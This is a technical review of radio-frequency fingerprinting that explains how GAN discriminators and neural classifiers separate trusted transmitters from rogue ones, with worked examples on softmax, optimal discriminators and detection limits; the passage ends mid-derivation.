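# Generative adversarial networks and deep neural networks for separating trusted from adversarial radio signals

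## Radio fingerprints, impostors and neural networks

Radio-frequency (RF) fingerprinting identifies a radio transmitter by the small, unintended distortions that its hardware leaves in every signal it sends. A receiver can use these distortions to tell trusted transmitters, which it should accept, from rogue transmitters, meaning all others. Most recent systems do this with a deep neural network trained on recorded signals. Some add a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce counterfeit signals and the other to detect them. *RFAL* (Roy, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) uses a GAN to filter out adversarial signals and a separate network to identify the trusted transmitter behind each signal that gets through.

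Such methods exist because ordinary identifiers are easy to forge. Ships, for example, broadcast their position, course and an identifying number over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* that this number is a writable field in an unauthenticated message. Anyone with a suitable radio can transmit under any ship's number to impersonate that ship, invent traffic or hide. Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018) noted in *ORACLE* that the network addresses of WiFi devices are also easy to forge.

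Cryptography is the standard remedy, but it does not suit every device. In their survey *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*, Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025) argue that low-cost connected devices often lack the computing power for public-key methods, and that refreshing shared secret keys across many such devices is hard. Fingerprinting is done entirely at the receiver, so it also works with equipment already in use. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Radio Frequency (RF) Fingerprinting*, Jagannath, Jagannath and Kumar (2022) present it as a complement to cryptography, which seems the safer reading of the evidence. They also distinguish identification, which attaches an identity to a device, from authentication, which proves that the device is what it claims to be.

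### What the receiver records

A digital receiver stores a radio signal as a stream of number pairs called I/Q samples. Each pair represents the signal's amplitude and its phase relative to the receiver's reference wave. The in-phase component, I, measures the part of the signal in step with the reference, and the quadrature component, Q, measures the part a quarter of a cycle away from it. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, and plot it as a point whose distance from the origin is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. The AIS receiver used by Abdul Razak and colleagues records 48,000 pairs a second, and their neural network processes blocks of 512 pairs, or about 10.7 milliseconds of signal.

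Zhang and colleagues describe what happens to a signal on its way into those samples with one equation:

y(t) = R( h(τ,t) ∗ F(x(t)) ) + n(t)

Here x is the signal the transmitter should send, F is the distortion from its hardware, h is the channel (the reflections, fading and other effects between the two antennas), R is the distortion from the receiver's hardware, and n is noise. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed copies of the signal that arrive over different paths. F is the RF fingerprint, but the receiver has only y, in which F is mixed with everything else.

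Several components contribute to F. The local oscillator, which produces the carrier wave, never runs at exactly its nominal frequency. The mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillators is called the carrier frequency offset. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) describes its effect as a progressive rotation of phase. An offset of 100 hertz turns every point around the origin by 36 degrees each millisecond. The mixer, which places the I and Q signals on the carrier, adds two more distortions. Its two branches differ slightly in gain and are not exactly 90 degrees apart, which is called I/Q imbalance. Some of the oscillator's signal also leaks through to the output and shifts all the points by the same amount, which is called DC offset. The power amplifier stops behaving linearly at high input levels, so it distorts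 the strong parts of a signal more than the weak ones.

Some of these traits are more dependable than others. Carrier frequency offset is easy to measure, but it depends on both the transmitter and the receiver, and it changes with temperature. Zhang and colleagues cite a seven-month study in which the offset varied quickly after a device was switched on and warmed up, although its mean stayed fairly stable. They advise removing the offset from the samples before they reach the network, at least for low-cost devices.

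### A gain mismatch in numbers

A small calculation shows how faint a fingerprint can be. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) is a common modulation that sends two bits at a time by choosing one of four points, one in each quadrant of the I/Q plane. Wong, Headley and Michaels (2018), in *Emitter Identification Using CNN IQ Imbalance Estimators*, model a gain mismatch by multiplying the I branch by 1 + α, and report that most earlier work tested α values around 0.05. If the four points start at distance 1 from the origin, a mismatch of α = 0.05 moves them as follows.

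| Intended point (I, Q) | Transmitted point (I, Q) | Intended angle | Transmitted angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.707, 0.707) | (0.742, 0.707) | 45° | 43.6° |
| (−0.707, 0.707) | (−0.742, 0.707) | 135° | 136.4° |
| (−0.707, −0.707) | (−0.742, −0.707) | 225° | 223.6° |
| (0.707, −0.707) | (0.742, −0.707) | 315° | 316.4° |

The square has become a slightly wide rectangle. The receiver still recovers the message because it decodes the bits from the signs of I and Q, and a shift of 0.035 is small compared with the 0.707 between each intended point and the nearest boundary. Rescaling the signal to a standard power, as many systems do, does not remove the distortion, because the ratio of width to height stays at 1.05.

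Noise makes the shift hard to detect. When the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise (20 decibels), random scatter along each axis has a standard deviation of about 0.071, twice the shift, so a single point is almost no help in detecting it. Averaging 128 points reduces the scatter of the mean to about 0.006, which makes the shift clear. This is one reason classifiers work on blocks of samples. In simulations, Wong and colleagues found that a neural network could estimate gain mismatch well from 1,024 samples, but phase mismatch was much harder to estimate.

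### What an adversary may send

The simplest adversary transmits with its own hardware under a false identifier and does not try to alter its fingerprint. Many published tests of "rogue detection" involve only this kind of adversary. An insider, meaning a trusted transmitter that uses the identifier of another trusted transmitter, is harder to detect. Its fingerprint is already on the receiver's list, so a check for unfamiliar hardware cannot catch it.

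Other adversaries try to reproduce the fingerprint. In a replay attack, the adversary records a trusted transmission and sends it again. The copy carries the original distortions, but Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, note that the replaying radio inevitably adds its own impairments, which limit how close the imitation can be. Replay also repeats the old message. In fuller impersonation, also called spoofing, the adversary builds a new signal that carries a message of its choice and that a receiver will attribute to a particular trusted transmitter.

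Primary user emulation is an attack on shared radio bands. In these bands, unlicensed radios may use a frequency while the licence holder, called the primary user, is silent, but they must leave when it returns. An adversary that imitates the primary user's signal can therefore clear the band for itself. Depending on how the other radios recognise the primary user, the adversary may only need to send the right type of signal, without imitating the fingerprint of a particular device.

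An adversary may also interfere with someone else's signal instead of faking its own identity. Jamming drowns the signal in noise or makes the classifier err about a legitimate device. A subtler method adds a small perturbation computed to cause a misclassification. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) lists primary user emulation among its possible uses. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), a perturbation designed to work across many inputs succeeded 81.7% of the time against fingerprint classifiers for devices using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology, with almost no prior knowledge of the system under attack. All of these attacks act on a classifier that has already been trained. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues,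 2020) distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the adversary corrupts the training data.

### How a network names a transmitter

The convolutional neural network of Sankhe and colleagues is a fairly typical identifier. Its input is a block of 128 I/Q samples, arranged in two rows (I and Q) of 128 columns. The first layer slides 50 small filters along each row, and each filter responds to a pattern across seven consecutive values. A second layer of 50 filters spans both rows, so it can detect relations between I and Q, where a gain or phase mismatch would appear. Two further layers, of 256 and 80 units, combine these responses, and a final layer produces one score for each known transmitter. During training, an optimisation routine adjusts all the filters and weights to reduce the error on blocks whose sender the designers know, but the designers don't specify I/Q imbalance or any other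 named impairment for the network to measure.

A drawback of that freedom is that the network can rely on anything that separates the recordings, including the channel if each device stayed in its own spot during recording. In two of Sankhe and colleagues' experiments with the same devices at different locations, accuracy was 98.6% and 87.1%.

The last step turns scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. For K known transmitters with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of transmitter k is

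p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

and the network's answer is the transmitter with the largest probability. The probabilities always add up to one, and none of them belongs to "somebody else". A stranger's signal therefore ends up under the name of whichever trusted transmitter it most resembles. Zhang and colleagues call this unacceptable for security, since the system then admits attackers. The literature calls such a classifier closed-set, and uses open-set recognition for methods that may also answer "none of these".

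Some systems reject any signal whose largest probability is low, but a signal from an unknown transmitter can still get a high probability because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a trusted signal produces scores of 10, 5 and 5 for three known transmitters. Softmax gives the first a probability of 98.7%. If an unknown transmitter's signal matches none of them well and produces −5, −10 and −10, every score is 15 lower but the differences are the same, so the first transmitter again gets 98.7%. Scores from real networks will not shift so uniformly, but *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) cites findings that networks assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs.

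The energy score, which Mondal and Sundaramoorthi prefer, recovers the lost information. It is the negative logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. In the example it is about −10 for the trusted signal and +5 for the unknown one, so a threshold between the two would separate them. Other systems measure how far a signal's internal features lie from those of enrolled devices. Some use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on trusted signals should reconstruct an unknown signal badly. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) describes a design that uses this reconstruction error to reject rogue devices and a separate layer to label the devices it accepts.

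The most direct approach is to train a network on examples of both trusted and rogue signals. But real attackers' signals are hard to collect, and a handful of stand-in devices may represent them poorly. A GAN is appealing because it can generate the missing examples.

### The generator and the discriminator

GANs date from 2014 and were originally designed to create realistic synthetic data such as images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a counterfeit, in this case a block of I/Q samples. A second network, the discriminator, takes a real or counterfeit block and outputs a score between 0 (counterfeit) and 1 (real).

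Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. First, the generator's weights stay fixed while it produces a batch of counterfeits, and the discriminator scores these along with blocks recorded from trusted transmitters. The optimisation routine adjusts the discriminator to raise its scores for the recordings and lower them for the counterfeits. The routine then holds the discriminator's weights fixed and adjusts the generator to raise the discriminator's scores for new counterfeits. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The generator never receives the recordings, so real signals influence it only through the discriminator.

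Early in training, the generator's fake signals are little better than noise, and the discriminator can reject them using crude differences from real signals. As the generator removes those differences, the discriminator has to rely on finer ones. Designers hope these include the hardware fingerprint, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee it.

In *Machine Learning in NextG Networks via Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ayanoglu, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe training as continuing until the counterfeits are indistinguishable from real data. That stopping point is right for building a good generator but awkward for building a detector, because a discriminator that can no longer tell the two apart can't work as a filter.

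### Filter first, then identify

In the two-stage arrangement, the defender trains a GAN on signals from the trusted transmitters and keeps the discriminator to screen received blocks. If a block's score falls below a threshold, the receiver rejects it. Otherwise, the block goes to the identifier, a deep neural network with an ordinary softmax output, which classifies it as coming from one of the trusted transmitters. In principle, this addresses the closed-set problem, because the discriminator should remove signals from unknown devices before they reach the identifier.

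The system depends on the discriminator to catch rogue signals, because the identifier will give any that get through a trusted name, often with high confidence. Errors on trusted signals also add up across the stages. If the discriminator wrongly rejects 5% of trusted signals and the identifier correctly names 95% of the rest, about 90% of trusted signals are named correctly.

The gate is designed to admit trusted hardware, so an insider passes it. The receiver can still catch the insider by comparing the hardware evidence with the identity in the message. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured the difference this makes in their ship data, using a distance-based detector without a GAN. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen trusted one.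 Against insiders, a test for unfamiliar hardware scored 0.500, which is chance level, while a test against the claimed ship's own fingerprint scored 0.991. A two-stage system could make a similar check by comparing the identifier's output with the claimed name, but the basic version does not.

### Counting the errors

A gate's detection rate is the share of adversarial signals it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of trusted signals it rejects. In *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a classifier with a confidence threshold rejected 96.7% of rogue samples and accepted 97.6% of genuine ones, so its false-alarm rate was 2.4%. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. AUROC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds, but anyone deploying the system still has to choose one.

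A threshold set at enrolment can become outdated. On recordings made at least ten days after enrolment, Abdul Razak and colleagues detected 88.8% of unknown ships with a 5.3% false-alarm rate, after resetting the threshold using newer trusted traffic. The original threshold would have produced a 20.9% false-alarm rate.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 signals in 10,000 are rogue. A gate that accepts every signal would be 99.9% accurate, even though it would miss all ten. A gate with a 96.7% detection rate and a 2.4% false-alarm rate would catch nearly all of them, but it would also reject about 240 trusted signals, so only about one alarm in 25 would be genuine.

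### Three uses of a GAN in defence

Papers that pair a GAN with a fingerprint classifier use the GAN for different purposes, and their results support different conclusions.

A GAN used as a detector is part of the working system, and its discriminator usually decides whether to accept a signal. Ayanoglu and colleagues also describe a method called AnoGAN, in which the defender freezes both networks and searches for the random input that makes the generator's output most similar to the received signal. If even the best match is poor, the defender treats the signal as abnormal.

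When a GAN is used to generate counterfeit signals for training, it is needed only before deployment. The defender adds its output to another classifier's training set as examples of what to reject. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi cite work from 2021 that used generated outliers this way instead of recordings from real unauthorised transmitters. The benefit depends on whether the counterfeits resemble the signals that real rogues would send.

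A GAN can play the attacker in an experiment by generating counterfeit signals for testing. *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* puts synthetic rogue signals into its test set alongside real ones. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they measure performance against only one generator. The problem is worse when the same GAN supplies both the detector and the test signals. *Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* (2020) raises this about the work of Roy and colleagues, whose fake signals came from their own model rather than an actual unauthorised device. A discriminator trained to reject one generator's output should do well on more of the same, but a real rogue radio has its own hardware impairments and channel, which that generator may never have produced.

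## What the theory says a GAN can and cannot detect

A discriminator's optimal score for a signal depends on how common that signal is among the trusted recordings and among the generator's counterfeits, and real rogue signals do not affect it. This follows from the training objective for the original GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014).

Let p_data(x) be the probability density of trusted signals, meaning how common a signal like x is among them, and let p_g(x) be the density of counterfeits. D(x) is the discriminator's score for x, and G(z) is the counterfeit that the generator makes from random numbers z. The objective is

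min_G max_D V(D, G), where V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over trusted recordings in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term is highest when D gives trusted recordings a score of 1, and the second is highest when D gives counterfeits a score of 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it.

To find the best discriminator against a fixed generator, write V as a sum over all possible signals. Each signal x contributes

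p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

and D can take a different value at each x, so each contribution can be maximised separately. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero at y = a/(a + b). The optimal discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The formula compares two densities, so a signal that almost never occurs among trusted recordings still scores near 1 if it is far rarer among counterfeits. Where both densities are zero, the formula is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there, but a real network produces a score for any input, including a signal from an unfamiliar transmitter that falls in that region.

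With the optimal discriminator D*, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore minimizes V by matching the trusted data exactly, so that p_g = p_data. D*(x) is then 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN is useless to the defender as a detector.

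Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof does not apply to neural networks, because it assumes training adjusts the functions directly, whereas real training adjusts weights. A discriminator can be a useful filter in practice only because real training does not reach that point.

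### Two equally strange rogues

Suppose a receiver measures one number, x, from each frame (a short block of signal). Trusted signals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The generator is slightly off, and its counterfeits follow N(1,1). Dividing one density by the other gives p_g(x)/p_data(x) = exp(x − 0.5), so

D*(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(x − 0.5))

The score falls as x increases and crosses 1/2 at x = 0.5. A rogue signal at x = 3 scores about 0.08, so the gate rejects it. A rogue signal at x = −3 is as far from the trusted mean but scores about 0.97, which is higher than the 0.62 for a signal at the centre of the trusted distribution. A rogue signal at x = −10 would score higher still.

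The discriminator has learned to classify samples on the right as counterfeit. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) argues more generally that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what its generator produced during training. *ALGAN* (2022) reports that discriminators trained only on normal data are poor at recognising anomalies. The same caution applies to the 99.9% accuracy that Roy and colleagues reported for their discriminator.

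### The most that any detector can achieve

Even a detector designed with full knowledge of the rogue's signals has a limit. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, treat the discriminator as a statistical test that decides which of two distributions a sample came from. Call the trusted distribution P and the adversarial one Q, and suppose that half of all signals come from each. A detector that accepts the signals in some region A is correct with probability

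½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q. The best accuracy is therefore 1/2 + TV/2. It is 50% if the distributions are identical and 100% if they do not overlap.

For N(0,1) and N(1,1), the total variation distance is about 0.38, so no detector can exceed 69% accuracy on a single frame. Several frames from one sender raise this limit. The average of 16 independent frames has a standard deviation of 1/4, which puts the two means four standard deviations apart instead of one. The best accuracy is then about 98%.

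That calculation assumes that the receiver knows the frames share a sender and that the frames' random errors are independent. Frames sent close together often share the same fading, temperature and receiver error. If the errors in each pair of frames have a correlation of 0.5, the best accuracy from 16 frames is only about 75%. If all 16 share exactly the same error, it stays at 69%. Treating consecutive frames as independent evidence in an experiment will overstate the receiver's accuracy.

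The limit depends on the features, so a better network cannot overcome it, though measuring additional features might. An adversary can also make detection harder by making Q more like P. The attacker in *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2020) trains a GAN to do this.

A detector trained on the wrong counterfeits can perform far below the limit. If a rogue's signals follow N(−3,1), the best possible detector would be about 93% accurate. The discriminator from the example, with its threshold at 1/2, would accept 69% of trusted signals and nearly every rogue signal, for an accuracy of about 35%, which is worse than random guessing.

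### What happens in real training

Early in training, the discriminator often rejects the generator's crude samples with near certainty. Small changes to the generator then barely alter the score, so the gradient is almost zero and gives little indication of which changes would help. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))), which has the same end point but gives a stronger gradient at the start.

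A discriminator can learn to separate real samples from generated ones even when the generated ones look convincing. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. They then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator whose images were already convincing. They also proved that if a discriminator is within ε of perfect, the generator's gradient under the original objective is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. At ε = 0.01, that is about 1% of M. The alternative objective avoids these small gradients, but they found that it makes the updates unstable.

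Part of their explanation is geometric. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into 128 I/Q pairs, or 256 values, can only reach a thin slice of the space of possible signals. A real recording, with noise in every sample, will almost never land on that slice. A discriminator could therefore score perfectly by rejecting the slice and accepting everything else, including every signal from a real rogue transmitter. Real networks are too smooth to learn exactly that rule, but the training objective doesn't penalize it.

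Another common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, trace it to the discriminator scoring each example separately. The gradients for many different outputs can point toward the same highly scored signal, and nothing pushes the outputs apart. Once they have converged, the discriminator learns to reject that signal and the outputs move elsewhere together. With several trusted transmitters, a collapsed generator might imitate only one, so the discriminator would not be trained on imitations of the others.

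Lin and colleagues address collapse by giving the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all counterfeit. An example using the total variation distance shows why this helps. Suppose one generator never imitates a fifth of the trusted signals but reproduces the rest in the right proportions. Another covers everything, but makes half of the signals 40% too often and the other half 40% too rarely. Both are at a distance of 0.2 from the trusted data, and *Comparison of Generative Adversarial Networks Architectures Which Reduce Mode Collapse* (2019) notes that generators at equal distances can differ greatly in how much they collapse. For pairs of samples, the distances become 0.36 and 0.24, so the discriminator can penalise the collapsed generator more heavily. On a test pattern of 25 separate clusters, a GAN whose discriminator received two samples at a time reproduced all 25.

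Stopping training early can avoid the useless discriminator that perfect training ends with. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that the discriminator's boundary tightens around the normal data as the counterfeits improve, but that detection later deteriorates as the scores drift towards 1/2. The best time to stop is between these stages, but it cannot be found from the training objective, which includes no rogue signals. A designer who uses a few known rogues to choose when to stop has partly fitted the detector to those rogues.

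Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, offer a reason why discriminators often work better than the 1/2 result suggests. A generator never matches a finite set of recordings exactly, and its misfits act as examples of anomalies. They analysed the Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which the score is not a probability and cannot change faster than the distance between signals. Wherever the generator produces signals, they proved, the optimal score is

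D*(x) = max_i [D*(x_i) − ‖x − x_i‖]

where x_i are the training recordings. The score therefore falls as a counterfeit gets further from the recordings that support it, which is how a detector should behave. But the theorem also shows that scores elsewhere have no effect on the objective, apart from those on the recordings themselves. It gives no assurance about a rogue in a region that the generator never visits.

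Many GAN detectors use more than the discriminator's final score. The AnoGAN method that Ayanoglu and colleagues describe compares a received signal with the closest match the generator can produce. It adds the difference between the two signals to the difference between the values they produce in a hidden layer of the discriminator. Han and colleagues suggest that this works because the match for an anomaly tends to look normal. Results vary widely. When Han and colleagues treated each handwritten digit in turn as the anomaly, one such method had an average AUROC of 0.799 and another had 0.496, which is no better than chance. Combining several generators and discriminators generally improved on single models.

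### Matching averages instead of fooling the discriminator

Salimans and colleagues proposed a different goal for the generator, called feature matching. Let f(x) be the values in a hidden layer of the discriminator. The generator's loss is the squared distance between the average features of real and counterfeit signals:

‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖²

Training is more stable because the generator no longer has to produce whatever signal currently scores highest. But many distributions share the same average. If two trusted transmitters produce a feature at −2 and +2 equally often, a generator that always produces 0 matches their average and has a perfect loss. Its counterfeits would train the discriminator to reject values between those of the two devices, which is useful, but would give it no training on signals at −5 or +5.

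This imprecision helped with classification. Salimans and colleagues used a GAN to train classifiers when only a few examples had labels. Feature matching produced much better classifiers than a method that let the discriminator compare examples within a batch, although the batch method produced more convincing images. Human judges could identify the batch method's fake digits only 52.4% of the time.

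### Trusted names plus one class for counterfeits

The classifiers in those experiments combine the filter and the identifier in one network. For K trusted transmitters, the network has K + 1 outputs, one for each transmitter and one for counterfeits. It learns to assign labelled recordings to the correct transmitter, unlabelled recordings to any of the K trusted classes, and generated signals to the counterfeit class. This is called a semi-supervised GAN because only some of the recordings have labels.

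Adding the same number to every score leaves softmax unchanged, so Salimans and colleagues fix the counterfeit score at zero. If the trusted scores are z₁ to z_K, the probability that a signal is real is

D(x) = Z(x) / (Z(x) + 1), where Z(x) = exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)

D separates the two signals used earlier to show the weakness of softmax. It is above 0.9999 for the trusted signal, with scores of 10, 5 and 5, and about 0.007 for the unknown signal, with scores of −5, −10 and −10. Ordinary softmax gave both 98.7%. D is the energy score, −log Z(x), converted into a probability, except that training now pushes D down for counterfeits.

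At the optimum, Z(x) = p_data(x)/p_g(x), assuming equal numbers of real and generated signals. Substituting this into the formula for D gives D* again. The merged network therefore misses the same signals as a separate discriminator. The rogue at x = −3 would still pass, and the network would also label it as one of the known transmitters.

In practice, the designs differ in what the network learns and how the receiver uses its outputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) compared them on images, using a large collection of photographs as the training outliers and no GAN. It showed that an ideal K + 1 network and an ideal separate filter contain the same information about whether an input is an outlier. It also found that multiplying the filter's score by the classifier's highest class probability often helps, since an input then scores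 well only if it looks real and clearly resembles one known class. A receiver with two separate networks could do this too, instead of ignoring the identifier when it decides whether to accept a signal.

The table gives their average detection rates on unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. All but the first row use a close variant of that product.

| Design | 10 known classes | 100 known classes |
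|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence only | 47.0% | 32.4% |
| Separate filter and classifier | 78.6% | 58.1% |
| Filter and classifier with shared layers | 83.9% | 66.9% |
| One network with K + 1 classes | 83.4% | 66.6% |

Sharing layers helped, and it mattered little whether the designers called the result a filter or an extra class. *Multi-subcarrier Physical Layer Authentication Using Channel State Information and Deep Learning* (St. Germain and Kragh, 2021) uses shared layers with simulated radio channels.

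The averages combine very different results for easy and hard outliers. With 10 known classes, the shared design detected all of the random noise but only about 41% of images from a similar collection of everyday objects. With 100 known classes, it detected 17% of similar images. A rogue radio of the same model as the trusted ones is probably closer to the hard case.

### Counterfeits that surround the trusted region

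The argument for training on GAN counterfeits is that they can be hard negatives, meaning signals that belong outside the trusted set but are close enough to it to force a tight boundary. Random noise is too easy to distinguish from trusted signals to do this. But a GAN is usually trained to produce counterfeits inside the trusted region, whereas hard negatives must lie outside it.

In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) examined this conflict in K + 1 networks. They proved that a generator that matches the data perfectly gives the classifier no guaranteed improvement over ordinary training on labelled examples. They recommend a "complement" generator, which fills the space around and between the classes but not the classes themselves. If every point in that space has a counterfeit within distance ε, and the network classifies all its training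 data correctly, every trusted class scores below Cε there, where C limits the size of the network's final weights. Denser coverage makes ε smaller, which reduces how far any trusted class can exceed the counterfeit score of zero. In a two-dimensional test with four spirals, they made counterfeits by scattering points evenly over a box and removing those on the spirals, and the resulting boundaries were almost perfect.

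The theorem applies only to the network's internal features within a bounded region. It guarantees nothing about a rogue transmitter whose features fall outside that region, and a rogue whose features match a trusted transmitter's will be accepted. Feature matching only partly meets the requirement. Dai and colleagues found that it places some counterfeits inside the trusted region, which makes the discriminator reject good signals, and that it can collapse and leave gaps uncovered.

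A simpler method surrounds the trusted data with artificial samples without using a generator. In *Learning The Likelihood Test With One-Class Classifiers for Physical Layer Authentication*, Ardizzon and Tomasin (2022) train a network to separate trusted channel measurements from artificial ones spread evenly over the whole range of possible values. The artificial measurements have a constant density u, which replaces p_g, so the optimal score becomes p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + u) and depends only on how common x is among trusted signals. Thresholding this score is equivalent to the likelihood test, the standard statistical method when nothing is known about the attacker. They prove that a network converges to this test if it is complex enough, has enough data and reaches the minimum of its training loss. They note that no such proof exists for GANs.

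In the one-feature example with both false-alarm rates set to 10%, the GAN's discriminator rejects everything above x = 1.28, and the likelihood test rejects everything more than 1.64 from zero.

| Adversarial signals | Detected by the GAN's discriminator | Detected by the likelihood test |
|---|---|---|
| N(1,1), the generator's own counterfeits | 39% | 26% |
| N(3,1) | 96% | 91% |
| N(−3,1) | about 0% | 91% |

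The discriminator is better at detecting rogue signals that resemble its generator's. The likelihood test is somewhat worse at detecting those, but it also detects signals that don't resemble them, so it is the safer choice here for a defender who does not know what the rogue's signals will look like.

This advantage is harder to obtain with raw signals. Ardizzon and Tomasin's simulated radio test used four features. If trusted values occupy half the range of each feature, one in 16 evenly spread artificial examples falls in the box that contains them. With 256 values, the proportion is about one in 10⁷⁷, so practically every artificial example is far from the trusted data and the network learns little about the boundary from it. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the same link between uniform noise and the likelihood test, and use it to explain why density estimates work badly on images.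 Ardizzon and Tomasin add that the network's behaviour is hard to predict outside the range covered in training, and that widening the range requires more examples and slower training. Evenly spread artificial examples therefore suit a small set of measured features, and a GAN is more useful for raw I/Q samples.

The two sources of negatives can also work together. Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve (2020), in *Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection*, train against both a generator and a fixed, broad noise distribution t(x). Leaving out the encoder in their full system, the optimal discriminator is

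D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + t(x) + p_g(x))

Training the discriminator to reject noise as well as generated signals remains useful even if the generator matches the trusted data. With noise spread evenly between −5 and 5 in the one-feature example, a signal at the trusted mean scores 0.44, and signals at 3 and −3 both score 0.04. The best generator under this objective provably avoids regions where trusted data are rare compared with the noise. A system trained this way outperformed earlier methods on data such as network intrusions and medical records, but it was not tested on radio signals, and the noise also has difficulty with large inputs. A defender who has recorded signals from real rogue transmitters can add them as further examples to reject. *Anomaly Detection by Leveraging Incomplete Anomalous Knowledge with Anomaly-Aware Bidirectional GANs* (2022) shows that known anomalies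 enter the optimal discriminator in a similar way and discourage the generator from imitating them.

All of these methods also need clean trusted data, because p_data describes whatever is in the training set. Suppose 10% of the recordings labelled as trusted came from a rogue whose signals are distributed as N(3,1). A discriminator trained against noise spread evenly between −5 and 5 would then score a signal at x = 3 at 0.31 instead of 0.04, and a threshold low enough to keep false alarms rare could admit it. St. Germain and Kragh establish identities by other means, such as cryptography, before they record training data, and acknowledge that their approach is vulnerable to an attack during this first session.

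## Laboratory tests in which the GAN makes the impostors

*Detection of Rogue RF Transmitters using Generative Adversarial Nets*, a 2019 conference paper by Roy, Mukherjee and colleagues, introduced the use of a GAN to filter out rogue transmitters. The team developed the approach into RFAL (Radio Frequency Adversarial Learning), published in a journal in 2020. In both of these early studies, the trusted signals came from real radios, but the only impostors were signals from the system's own generator. Although the reported accuracy was almost perfect, the results are therefore weak evidence about real rogue radios.

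### How RFAL works

Roy and colleagues used eight Universal Software Radio Peripherals (USRPs) as the trusted transmitters. These are software-defined radios (SDRs), radios with programmable signal processing. The receiver was an RTL-SDR, an inexpensive radio built around a television tuner chip. It recorded the transmitters over the air in a laboratory, and the networks took the raw I/Q samples as input.

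RFAL trained a GAN on these recordings and used the discriminator as the gate. The identifier then attributed each accepted signal to one of the eight radios, using features that RFAL had already learned from the I/Q data as fingerprints. Reusing these features links the two stages more closely than in the basic arrangement. This seems a reasonable choice, because sharing layers between a filter and a classifier improved detection in the image tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

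Roy and colleagues hoped the networks would learn hardware traits such as I/Q imbalance, but raw samples also contain the carrier frequency offset and channel effects.

*Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* describes a later GAN with settings "inspired by" RFAL's. Its layer sizes may differ from RFAL's but give an idea of the scale. The generator passes random numbers through layers of 2,048, 4,096 and 1,440 units, and the last layer's output forms a block of 720 I/Q pairs. The discriminator slides 64 filters of width 7 along the block, then 128 filters of width 5 along the result. A layer of 128 units combines their responses, and a final unit produces the score. Both networks train for 3,000 passes through the recordings.

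The discriminator in this later design minimises a squared error instead of the logarithms in the original GAN objective. If its target is 1 for recordings and 0 for counterfeits, each signal x contributes

p_data(x) (D(x) − 1)² + p_g(x) D(x)²

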